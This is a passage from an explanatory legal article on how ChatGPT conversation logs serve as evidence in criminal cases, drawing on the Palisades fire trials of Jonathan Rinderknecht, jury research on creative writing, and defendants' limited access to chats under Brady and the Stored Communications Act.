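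Chats can also mislead in ways that searches rarely do, because people use chatbots to role-play and to write fiction, such as a murderer's diary. A chat also mixes the user's ideas with the model's, while a search history contains only what the user chose to look up. A chat is better evidence than a search when the user volunteers specific facts about a real event, as Schaefer did, but may be worse when the conversation is mostly about feelings or imagined scenes.

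### How jurors and judges read these records

No published research appears to have tested how jurors or judges interpret chat logs. The closest work concerns other private or creative writing. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Fischoff gave students a description of a young man and showed some of them violent rap lyrics the man had written. Reading the lyrics damaged students' opinion of his character more than learning that he was charged with murder. Jurors might react similarly to a dark story that someone wrote with ChatGPT, though rating a stranger's character is very different from deciding a verdict.

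The two Palisades juries offer some evidence of how chat logs affect verdicts, but it is hard to interpret. The first jury heard a great deal about Rinderknecht's chats and mostly voted to acquit him. One juror who did so told reporters, "There's just not enough proof", according to KEYT. *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026) reports that jurors at the retrial cited his own testimony as key evidence. Lawyers quoted by the Daily Journal after the first trial thought the prosecutors' hardest task was connecting the small fire on New Year's Day with the disaster a week later, and nothing he typed could establish that connection. The chats seem not to have decided either trial, but a few jurors' remarks are not enough to rule out a smaller influence.

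### When the log helps the accused

A log can help the defence if it lacks incriminating searches. Haney got Montevidoni to agree that he had found no searches about arson or about which device would best start a fire. Their absence from 8,000 interactions is some evidence for the defence, because someone who asks ChatGPT about so much else might well have asked about this too.

But this argument risks letting in evidence that the judge had excluded. Judge Hwang had kept out evidence that Rinderknecht once burned a Bible and later threatened to burn down his sister's house. Prosecutors argued that questions from his lawyer, Haney, had given jurors a false impression and that they should now hear this evidence. Hwang refused, but she warned Haney not to claim in his closing speech that his client had no history of burning things or threatening to, according to the Miami Herald's *In Palisades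 fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible*.

A log can also support a claim of self-defence, or an alibi if it shows the accused typing at home during the crime. The woman's questions about shelters and how to leave her husband safely would suggest that she was planning to escape, and they might show that she was afraid of him before the stabbing.

A defendant can export her own chat history if she still has access to her account. If the police hold her phone and the provider has banned her, she may depend on the prosecutors' copy. In federal cases, defendants can generally inspect data the government took from them or plans to use at trial. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must also disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Neither rule requires prosecutors to look for helpful chats they never collected.

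Other people's chats are much harder for a defendant to get. If the woman believed that her husband's business partner had stabbed him and then told ChatGPT about it, the police could seek a warrant for the partner's account, but she could not. The Stored Communications Act has no exception for a defendant's subpoena. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Wint* (2019), the District of Columbia's highest court held that the Act bars providers from disclosing covered communications in response to defendants' subpoenas. The 2024 California ruling about Snap and Meta, which took a narrower view of the Act, also began with a request from a defendant, who was charged with murdering his brother and wanted the brother's messages.

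Delay makes this worse for the defence, because the police can order a provider to preserve an account but the Act gives defendants no such power. If the partner deleted his chats, they could be permanently gone within a month, perhaps before the woman's lawyer had persuaded anyone to ask for them.
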